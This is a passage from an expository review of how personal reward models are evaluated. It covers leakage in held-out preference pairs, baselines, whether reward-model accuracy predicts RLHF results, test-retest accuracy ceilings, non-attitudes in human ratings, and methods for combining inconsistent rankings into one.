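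In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between two candidate reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute TAC came from the task's own performance measure, so the score in effect gave participants information about the correct answer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a human expert's choices instead. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. The final rewards from those who had TAC trained policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those without it. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The same paper also turns TAC into a training objective, and a reward model trained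 that way needs to be tested on comparisons that were not used in training.

It is unclear how many comparisons TAC needs. In the first study's small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), using a set of 400 preferences about a racing game, found that TAC did not reliably predict which rewards would succeed until the number of preferences passed a certain threshold. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40 preferences.

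### When the training answers give away the test

Suppose a person ranks five handovers, which gives ten pairs. A researcher hides one pair at random and trains on the other nine. If the hidden pair are not neighbors in the ranking, a third handover lies between them. The training data then show that the first beat the third and the third beat the second, which settles the answer. Six of the ten pairs are like this. The other four are neighbors, and for those the training data give no help. A learner that knows nothing at all about the handovers therefore scores

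0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

The learner doesn't need to deduce anything, because counting how often each handover won gives the same result. For a ranking of N items the score is 1 − 1/N, which is 90% with ten items and 95% with twenty. Hiding more pairs lowers the score only a little. With five items and two of their ten pairs hidden, as in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a learner that deduces what it can and guesses the rest still gets about 77%.

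The ten pairs in a ranking of five items are not independent. Ten yes-or-no answers could carry ten bits of information, but five items have only 120 possible rankings, so a ranking carries at most 6.9 bits. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) corrects for this when fitting a model to a complete set of comparisons by giving each pair a reduced weight, which is 0.69 for five items. The paper calls this correction a heuristic. Ignoring the dependence also makes the reported margins of error too narrow.

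The leak is smaller when the person answers each pair separately, because those answers may contradict one another. It also matters less for a model with two feature weights than for a neural network that can in effect memorize a score for every item. But 80% accuracy on pairs split this way is not evidence that either model has learned what the person cares about.

Researchers can also leak information by trying several models and reporting the best. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures leakage by running clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on the same data, and notes that even the clean version's results are somewhat inflated wherever it reports the best of several candidates. The inflation can be large with one person's data. Suppose a researcher tests ten models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 50 held-out choices. Chance alone moves each result by about 6.5 points.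 If the models' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 80% on average. Models tested on the same choices tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation, but the best model still needs to be tested on new choices.

### What to hold out

| Held out | What a good score suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | The model can fill gaps among options the person has already compared | The other pairs may give the answer away |
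| Whole rankings | It can order a set the person has not ranked before | Items that recur in other rankings still leak |
| Items, with every comparison involving them | It can judge options new to it | A few unusual items can dominate the result |
| Later sessions | What it learned still holds on another day | A failure may mean the person changed |
| People | The method works for newcomers | It tests personal preferences only if the newcomer answers some questions first |

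Holding out items is the natural test for a robot that will learn new movements. The speed-only weights (1, 0) tie with the true weights on A, B and C, but if the researcher holds out the gentle handover D and tests on its three comparisons, the speed-only weights score 47% and the true weights 83%.

This split doesn't suit methods that learn a separate score or profile for each item without using features, because they can only guess about items they haven't encountered. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) therefore treats it as an advantage that its training sets include every item. That is reasonable if the aim is to complete a table of known items, such as 100 kinds of sushi, but it doesn't test how well a model predicts reactions to new ones.

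The choice of split can even reverse a comparison between methods. Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the same data, starting from the same language models. One computes its score from the model's internal representation of a reply, and the other from the probability the language model assigns to the reply. The first type was usually more accurate on new examples similar to the training data and on paraphrased or translated replies. When they switched to mathematics and code, the second type did as well or better.

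Holding out all of a person's choices tests whether a method can predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on. It may do well because it has learned what most people like, without learning anything about any one of them. To test whether it learns an individual's preferences, researchers need to give the model some of a held-out person's choices and test it on the rest.

### Questions the learner chose

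Many systems save the person's time by asking only the most informative questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly draws imaginary trajectories and asks about the pair on which the candidate rewards disagree most. Many of the trajectories are physically impossible, but the answers are still useful for training.

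The questions a learner chooses to ask would make a poor test set. Informative questions are often close calls, which nobody could predict well. For example, a learner that mostly asks about A against B would be tested on questions where even the true weights are right only 62% of the time, compared with 77% over all three pairs. Its accuracy would look bad for reasons unrelated to the model. And if two methods each choose their own questions, their scores aren't comparable because the test sets differ.

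Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by computing TAC on 500 separate trajectories from policies trained on the true reward, which is possible only in simulation. With real people, the simplest solution is to mix in some randomly drawn questions, the same for every method, and never train on the answers. The researcher should draw these questions from the options the person will face, and may want to add questions about rare but important options that a random draw would miss.

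### The average person as the baseline

The appropriate baseline for a personal reward model is a model of the average person, fitted to other people's answers with the same features and method. Researchers often use chance instead, which is far too easy to beat. Almost everyone prefers a robot that doesn't spill the coffee, so a model can predict many of a person's answers without knowing who they are.

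Suppose someone agrees with the majority on 70% of the held-out questions. The average-person model scores 70% for them, and a personal model scores 75%. The personal model is 25 points better than chance, but only 5 points better than a model that uses none of this person's answers. The significance of those 5 points depends on the accuracy ceiling, since no model can fully predict someone who doesn't always repeat their own answers. If the ceiling is 80%, the personal model has achieved half of the possible improvement over the average-person model.

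Including many questions with obvious answers raises both models' scores and makes the difference between them harder to detect. Testing only on questions where the person went against the majority guarantees that the average-person model is wrong every time, and it counts the person's careless slips as individual taste. It is fairer to select questions on which other people are divided, without looking at how this person answered.

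### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy gives every held-out pair equal weight, but the pairs aren't equally important when a machine uses the reward model to find the options with the highest scores.

If a reward model ranks 1,000 possible chatbot replies in exactly the person's order, except that it puts the worst reply first, it gets 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.8%. A system that searches all 1,000 for the highest score will still deliver the worst reply every time. Conversely, a model with low accuracy can lead to the best choice. If it correctly identifies the best of ten options but reverses the order of the other nine, it gets 9 of 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, and its regret is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

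The damage depends on how extensively the system searches for high-scoring replies. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N replies and the system delivers the one with the highest score. If 16 replies are drawn at random from the 1,000, they include the misjudged one only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it changes the language model and can make it produce such replies more and more often.

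Real reward models also rank differently on different measures. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) tests reward models on video. Skywork-VL-Reward beat IXC-2.5-Reward in pairwise comparisons, 74.4% to 74.0%, but IXC-2.5-Reward picked the best reply more often, 48.7% of the time against 46.7%. These differences are small, though leaderboards rank models by differences of this size.

### Whether accuracy predicts results

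Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, were among the first to test this systematically for language models. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the improvement from optimizing the estimate with the improvement from optimizing the "true" reward.

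Accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Ranking five replies per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly. Calibration error barely predicted the result, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

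Wen and colleagues also considered the case where a learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Accuracy alone would then determine how much true reward comes with each extra point of learned reward. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, accuracy would be 75%, and each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. Some of their models did not fit this pattern. In some pairings the true reward even fell as optimization continued, which independent noise of this kind can't cause. The errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scoring replies.

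*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models with real users, where that experiment had used another reward model in place of people. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human choices between chatbot replies, along with questions that have checkable answers. To validate the benchmark, the researchers used each of nine leading reward models to label training data for a separate copy of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then entered the copies anonymously on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two replies, and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly lower than the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

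Accuracy on human choices predicted these ratings better than any other measure, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 overall. Rank correlations had almost no predictive value, but they compared rankings of 20 chatbots, which is much coarser than ordering individual replies. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training.

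With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also examined a dozen measures in a dozen categories, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. They trained with a method that learns from a fixed set of replies, and they warn that PPO may behave differently.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones from real users. On most of them, the reward model must find the one good reply among four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-N selection from 16 replies.

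The results for PPO were different. Among 17 reward models, those with low benchmark scores gave weaker results, but scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same final performance. Some top scorers did badly. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different starting models, and it also dropped when their training prompts didn't match. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The study is good evidence that accuracy is informative for best-of-N selection, although success here mostly meant correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, not the satisfaction of any particular person.

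Later work has mostly confirmed that a reward model's accuracy is only weakly linked to the results of reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the two for reward models that write out a judgment. On one of its benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, and differences that small could hardly predict much. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models chosen to span a wide range of benchmark scores. The correlation still stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

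One explanation, from Shang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning mainly reinforces replies that the language model already produces fairly often and that score above its current average, so misjudging a rare or below-average reply changes little. Some errors even help. Suppose the best reply has a true reward of 1, a common but mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. Training can get stuck on the mediocre reply for a very long time, and a reward model that wrongly scores it at −1 leads to the best reply sooner. The researchers tried an adjusted accuracy that does not penalize mistakes about replies scoring below the language model's average. It usually predicted results better, but still not well. Their "true" reward was again another reward model.

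For personal reward models, the evidence is thinner and mixed. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that accuracy is a very poor way to choose a model for reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers a reply as the language model writes it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its accuracy scores track the results of both best-of-N selection and PPO much better than other benchmarks do. These findings may not conflict, since a model trained to judge finished replies has not been trained on partial ones. A robot that picks from a short list of known handovers is closest to best-of-N selection, so held-out accuracy on that list should be a fair guide to how well it will choose. If the robot instead uses the reward to invent new movements, some may be unlike anything in the test set, and held-out accuracy is little guide to how well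 the model will score those.

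## How consistently people choose, and the limit this sets on accuracy

Even a reward model that captures a person's preferences exactly can mispredict many of their choices, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Researchers measure this by asking the same questions twice, some time apart, and counting how often the answers match. This test–retest agreement gives a rough estimate of the accuracy ceiling, the highest share of the person's choices that any model could predict.

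### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a person picks the first of two options with probability p every time they see the pair, and each answer is independent of the one before. They pick the first option on both occasions with probability p² and the second on both with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

No model can tell which way the person will waver on a given day. It can only name the option they pick more often, so

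best accuracy = max(p, 1 − p).

For the three handovers, with the true weights and Bradley–Terry choices, this gives:

| Pair | Agreement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53% | 62% |
| B and C | 70% | 82% |
| A and C | 79% | 88% |
| Average | 67% | 77% |

Agreement is lower than the best model's accuracy in every row because an unusual answer on either occasion can cause a mismatch, while the model is wrong only when the one answer it is predicting is unusual.

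A real study yields only the average agreement over many questions, A. This doesn't determine the ceiling, but it does confine it:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The lower limit holds because a person's first answer correctly predicts their second a share A of the time, and the best model does at least as well. For the upper limit, the two earlier formulas together give the best accuracy on a single question as (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. This curve flattens as agreement rises, so if some questions are harder than others, the average accuracy is lower than the value the formula gives for the average agreement. For the handovers, an agreement of 67% puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%, and the true ceiling is 77%.

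Two people who repeat their answers equally often can have very different ceilings. Suppose both repeat 68% of their answers. One picks their favorite 80% of the time on every question, so their ceiling is 80%. The other is certain about 36% of the questions and chooses at random on the rest, so their ceiling is 68%. Asking every question a third time would not distinguish them, because the chance that all three answers match depends only on how often two answers match. A fourth round would help, because the first person would split two against two on 15% of the questions and the second on 24%.

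The ceiling applies to predicting single choices. A researcher can raise it by predicting the majority of several answers. For A against B, the majority of five answers favors A 72% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent, that the person doesn't change their mind between them, and that the model makes the same prediction each time the question comes up. If any of these assumptions fails, it can distort the result.

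People may remember and repeat their first answer. If the person comparing A with B does this half the time, agreement rises from 53% to 76%. The formula then gives a ceiling between 76% and 86%, even though the best accuracy any model can achieve on a new question of this kind is 62%.

A change of mind has the opposite effect. Suppose someone is perfectly consistent on any given day but reverses a fifth of their preferences before the second session. Agreement between the sessions is 80%, which implies a ceiling of at most 89%, although a good enough model could have predicted every answer in the first session. So if a reward model beats the estimated ceiling on answers from the same day, the result may be valid.

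Some variation is also predictable. A person might take whichever option appears first whenever the choice is close. If the researcher shuffles the order before the retest, those answers will match only half the time, but a model given the order can predict all of them. This accuracy reflects the person's habit rather than a preference between the options.

### A retest of preferences between chatbot replies

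*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports both a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices and a retest of those people. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. For each question, one of three language models, picked at random, wrote both replies, one with access to stored facts about the person and one without. Participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

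Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to their answers.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

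The reward model compares the two replies on 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether they make unwarranted assumptions about the user. It uses some participants' choices to learn how much each feature counts, then predicts the choices of other participants. Its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 55.0% for always predicting the reply written without personal facts.

The paper describes the model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the test–retest figure of 73.9%, but 73.9% is the lowest value the accuracy ceiling could have under the formula's assumptions. The model has achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the 55.0% baseline if the ceiling is 73.9%, but only about 60% if the ceiling is 85%.

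The 72.8% also covers only the 291 comparisons in which the person called one reply much better. The researchers dropped ties and slight preferences because people rarely repeated the slight ones. Measuring the model against the 68–80% ceiling for all comparisons would therefore make it look closer to perfect than it is.

Filtering out weak preferences can raise a model's score even though the model is no better. If a researcher drops the close call between A and B from the handover test, the accuracy of the true weights rises from 77% to 85%. The accuracy of the weights (0.7, 1), which wrongly put B ahead of A, rises from 69% to the same 85%, because the dropped question was the only one that could reveal this error. Mistakes about weak preferences usually matter less to the person, so the filter is defensible, but the resulting score doesn't measure accuracy on the person's choices in general.

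The true ceiling could exceed even the upper limit of 85%, because the study selected comparisons by the strength of the first answer alone. In the earlier example with random nudges, if the person reports a strong preference between A and B whenever the nudged gap exceeds 1.5 points, their strong answers favor A 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all their answers. A repeat answer that isn't selected for strength matches a strong first answer 55% of the time. From that rate, the formula gives a ceiling of at most 65%, but the real ceiling for the strong answers is 69%.

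A more basic problem is that the retest was small. Choices matched in 34 of the 46 comparisons with strong preferences, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%, which puts the possible ceiling on accuracy between 60% and 91%. Even these ranges assume that the comparisons are independent, although they came from at most ten people. If strength of preference had no effect on agreement, a difference as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would still arise by chance about one time in six.

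The treatment of ties adds some uncertainty. Agreement means that the person preferred the same reply both times, so switching to "about the same" presumably counts as a failure, as a reversal does. If ten of the 24 failures were switches of that kind, agreement among the remaining comparisons would be 78%. The retest is reasonable evidence that these people often changed their answers within three days, but it doesn't set a precise limit on a reward model's accuracy.

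### The magic barrier

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict how people will rate things such as films, ran into this problem much earlier. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, studied the noise in users' ratings. Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, then derived the "magic barrier", the limit that such noise sets on accuracy.

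The usual score for predicted ratings is the root-mean-square error: square each error, average the squares and take the square root. If someone gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, the best prediction is 3.5, and it is always wrong by half a star. In general the best prediction is the person's average rating for the film, and its average squared error is the variance of their ratings. So

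magic barrier = √(average variance of a person's repeated ratings of the same item).

Ratings are more convenient than choices here. Half the average squared difference between two independent ratings of the same film estimates the variance, so two rounds are enough to estimate the barrier itself rather than just a range. In the case study by Said and colleagues, 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had rated before.

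Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked 67 people to rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to make earlier ratings harder to remember. Only 35% of the participants gave constant ratings, while about half used two different values and 15% used three or more. They estimated the magic barrier at 0.73 on a five-star scale.

They then applied the same variation to the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, and estimated its barrier at 0.67. The winning entry had an error of 0.86, so they concluded that predictions could still improve. This assumes that Netflix users' ratings of films vary as much as the participants' ratings of trailers did. The calculation also included only the 213 cases out of 335 in which a person's rating of a trailer varied. Including the other cases would lower the first estimate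 from 0.73 to about 0.58, and would presumably lower the Netflix estimate too. That would strengthen their conclusion about Netflix, but it also means that the estimated barrier depends considerably on which cases one includes.

The study also illustrates how rankings can change close to the barrier. Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial recommenders against each round of ratings, and the recommenders' order changed from round to round, even though one of them made the best possible predictions for these people. Two reward models near a person's accuracy ceiling could also swap places if the person answered the test questions again.

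### Whether there is a preference to recover

All these calculations treat variation in people's choices as noise around a fixed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this fixed preference often doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues say the field has put great effort into modeling these judgments and very little into checking whether they express preferences.

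Their argument draws on decades of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and attribute them to a wish to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

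The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. The answer reflects something the person cares about, but other considerations might come to mind on another occasion. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher number when they evaluate each on a scale.

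Such reversals are a problem for reward modeling because a retest may not reveal them. A person could repeat all their choices and ratings perfectly, and the choices could still imply the opposite order from the ratings. A model fitted to the choices and a model fitted to the ratings would each predict held-out answers of its own kind well. But if the person has a true preference, at least one of the models would be wrong about it.

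### Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains conversations in which people scored chatbot replies. The researchers collected pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

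This rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check in the paper with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. Many of the differences may also be legitimate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, so in some of the others the person may have liked one reply better.

The researchers therefore examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. They sorted each case by what best explained it:

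| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

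The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, as they acknowledge. They also inferred the reason for each inconsistency from the content, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, a result that criterion nearly guarantees. Someone might also score the same greeting differently because of what came before it in the conversation.

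The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has 100 people's ratings of how harmful the same 150 requests to a chatbot are, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests. For the three pairs they judged equivalent in meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

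In the other four pairs, the researchers meant one request to be clearly worse, but people rated the milder one at least 15 points higher in about 8% of cases. The researchers interpret these reversals as signs of non-attitudes, and the large gaps within equivalent pairs as signs of constructed preferences that depend on wording.

The results show that the same person can rate similar requests very differently, but not that the wording was responsible. For the two equivalent requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. If the wording had shifted everyone's ratings in the same direction, the averages would have differed. Wording may have shifted different people's ratings in opposite directions, but random noise would produce the same pattern, and there were no exact repeats to distinguish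 the two. The two reactor requests had different averages, 80 and 65. That could be a framing effect, or people may reasonably have seen a difference where the one researcher who classified the pairs saw none.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency is biased in one direction. They split the PluriHarms participants into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. However, they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary among different requests on the same theme, relative to the variation among randomly chosen requests. Someone who distinguishes a parent's worried question about child safety from a predator's request will therefore score as less consistent than someone who rates everything on that theme close to 100, though the first person's judgments may be perfectly stable.

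On Moviepilot, users whose ratings varied more within a category of films also tended to change their ratings more when asked again, but the correlation was only about 0.4. Variation within a category is therefore some evidence that a person's ratings are unstable, but it only weakly supports the claim that unstable people judge harm more leniently.

Two figures in the paper's abstract also seem too high. The abstract says that filtering out inconsistent people shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the more and less consistent halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. The abstract also says that this filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%). The 18.6% may come from adding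 the 11 verdicts that changed when only the less consistent half was kept, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless work doesn't explain most of the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the question. Their evidence rules out a few people who never read anything as the main cause, but people who are usually careful could still have occasional lapses. A score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the prompt looks very much like such a lapse.

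Another objection is that a statistical model could handle all of this by giving each person and each question its own noise level, so that uninformative answers would have little influence. The researchers respond that different causes need different remedies. A non-attitude should be excluded or given less weight, whereas a framing effect requires a better question. This seems right, because we can't infer from a noise level fitted to answers about one wording how the person would have answered another.

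Ghafouri and colleagues point out that systematic errors don't average out over many people, which weakens one possible defense of current practice. A reward model of a single person can't rely on averaging over people, but averaging that person's repeated answers can serve the same purpose if the variation in them really is noise.

The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other, and that someone who picks an option 75% of the time can have a real but weak preference. They also leave open how common non-attitudes are and whether filtering them out would improve reward models. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for stable preferences. They found that tailoring predictions to the individual made them significantly more accurate, which would hardly be possible if most ratings did not reflect stable preferences.

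### Telling the explanations apart

If a person changes their answer once when a question is repeated, the change could reflect noise, a change of mind, a framing effect or the lack of any preference. Researchers can tell these apart only by varying how and when they repeat the question.

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | They vary but lean toward one option | Repeat the identical question several times within a short period |
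| Drift (a change of mind) | They match less often as time passes | Compare repeats after a short delay and a long one |
| Framing effect | They change with the wording or the order | Reword some questions and repeat others unchanged, after the same delay |
| No preference | They split about evenly and don't fit the person's other answers | Offer "no preference" as an answer, and try improving one option slightly |

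For example, suppose a person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked identical questions twice on the same day. The other 20% of answers change because of noise alone. If only 70% match after a month, and the questions are all about equally difficult, roughly one in six of the person's preferences has reversed. If 65% match on the same day when the researcher rewords the questions, the new wording has reversed one in four. Without the 80% baseline, the researcher could not tell how much of either drop was due to time or wording.

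The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because someone who is indifferent between two options will also split their answers evenly. Improving one option slightly should lead an indifferent person to choose it, while someone with no settled view may keep wavering. The distinction hardly matters when a robot or chatbot only has to choose between those two options, since neither choice goes against anything the person wants. It matters more when a reward model uses the same random answers to infer feature weights, because those weights also affect its choices between options the person does care about.

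Such tests demand a lot of effort from a single person. As a less demanding routine, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between, so that each person answers at least 15 to 20 of them twice. That is enough to detect someone who answers at random, but far too few to estimate an individual's accuracy ceiling, since with 20 repeats and 68% agreement the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 300 repeated questions, and few people would answer that many without getting bored or remembering some of their earlier answers.

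The results of these tests also affect what a reward model should try to recover. If the variation is noise, more answers will gradually reveal the preference behind it. If the person has changed their mind, recent answers should count for more than old ones. If the framing effect is strong, no single reward function fits the answers to both wordings unless it treats the wording itself as something the person cares about. Somebody then has to decide which wording reveals the real preference, and more answers to the same questions won't settle that.

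## One person's consolidated ranking as the stand-in ground truth

When a person's answers contradict one another, researchers often combine them into a single ranking and treat it, or sometimes only its top option, as what the person really prefers. This consolidated ranking serves as the ground truth in an evaluation because the true reward can't be observed. It is a sensible stand-in, since it comes from the person and combining many answers should cancel some of the noise. But it depends on the rule used to combine the answers, and it doesn't specify how much weight the person gives each feature.

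### Four ways to build the ranking

Re-ranking earlier winners works like a knockout tournament. The person ranks several small groups of options, then ranks the winners against one another. This covers many options with few questions because the losers are not ranked again. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* mentions the use of single- and double-elimination tournaments in hearing-aid research.

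A person can also rank items by repeatedly removing the one they like least. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences from User Tagging Behavior for Personalization* (Nwana and Chen, 2015), 391 people did this with the five tags they had given each photograph in a set of five. To check each ranking, the researchers asked the person to choose again between two of the tags. In 1,114 of 1,500 sets, the repeated choice matched the ranking for at least four of the five photographs. If every repeat was equally likely to match, the match rate was about 80%. That is much better than guessing, but each check covered only one of the ten possible pairs, which isn't enough to confirm a whole ranking, and six of those ten pairs don't include the favorite.

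A simpler method is to count how often the person chose each option over another. *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction* plots this for each listener with hearing loss, with the noise-reduction settings as the options. When the answers are rankings, counting wins gives the Borda count, in which an option gets one point for every option ranked below it.

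Researchers can also fit a separate Bradley–Terry score to each option. If the person has compared every pair equally often, the scores put the options in the same order as the win counts. The two orders can differ when some options have faced stronger opponents than others.

The last method looks for the order that reverses the fewest of the person's answers. When the answers are rankings, this is the Kemeny rule, which counts the pairs on which an order disagrees with each ranking. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved that this problem is NP-hard even for three rankings, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Five robot movements have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can check them all.

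These methods can disagree about the favorite. Suppose a person compares each pair of the handovers A, B and C ten times. They prefer A to B six times, A to C seven times and B to C all ten times.

| Method | Result | Favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one question per round | Depends on luck and on who meets first | A or B, most often |
| Counting wins | A 13, B 14, C 3 | B |
| Bradley–Terry scores | B is 0.16 ahead of A | B |
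| Fewest reversals | A, B, C reverses 7 answers; B, A, C reverses 9 | A |

At these rates, A wins 60% of the time if a knockout starts with B against C, but B wins 58% of the time if it starts with A against C. The choice between the other methods depends on how the person makes mistakes. If they choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, B's 10–0 result against C is useful evidence about B's quality, so B is the better guess. If the researcher assumes only that the person picks the better option more than half the time, as Chambers and colleagues did, the size of that win means little, and A is the better guess.

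The choice of ranking method made a large difference in *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026). The study ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. It used both Bradley–Terry scores and Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts both competitors' ratings after every contest. With the same votes, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry.

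Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture fundamentally different signals and suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. This seems doubtful, because Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. The rankings more likely differ because there is so little data. Users had an average of 59 queries each, so a typical chatbot took part in about six of a user's votes. Maximum-likelihood scores are very unstable with so few votes, while Elo starts every chatbot at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote. A researcher who treated the Bradley–Terry rankings as these users' true preferences would probably mistake a lot of noise for preference.

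### The case for a single ranking, and what it hides

Economists face the same problem when they want to know what is good for a person whose choices are inconsistent. One cautious rule, from Bernheim and Rangel, ranks one option above another only if the person never chose the second when the first was available. In the example with thirty answers, this rule puts B above C and leaves A unranked, and after enough noisy answers it would leave every option unranked.

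Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose using the ranking closest to the person's choices. For each choice, they count how many of the available options the ranking places above the chosen one, and they pick the ranking with the lowest total. Choosing the option ranked second of five adds 1 to the total, and choosing the one ranked last adds 4. When every choice is between two options, this method picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices.

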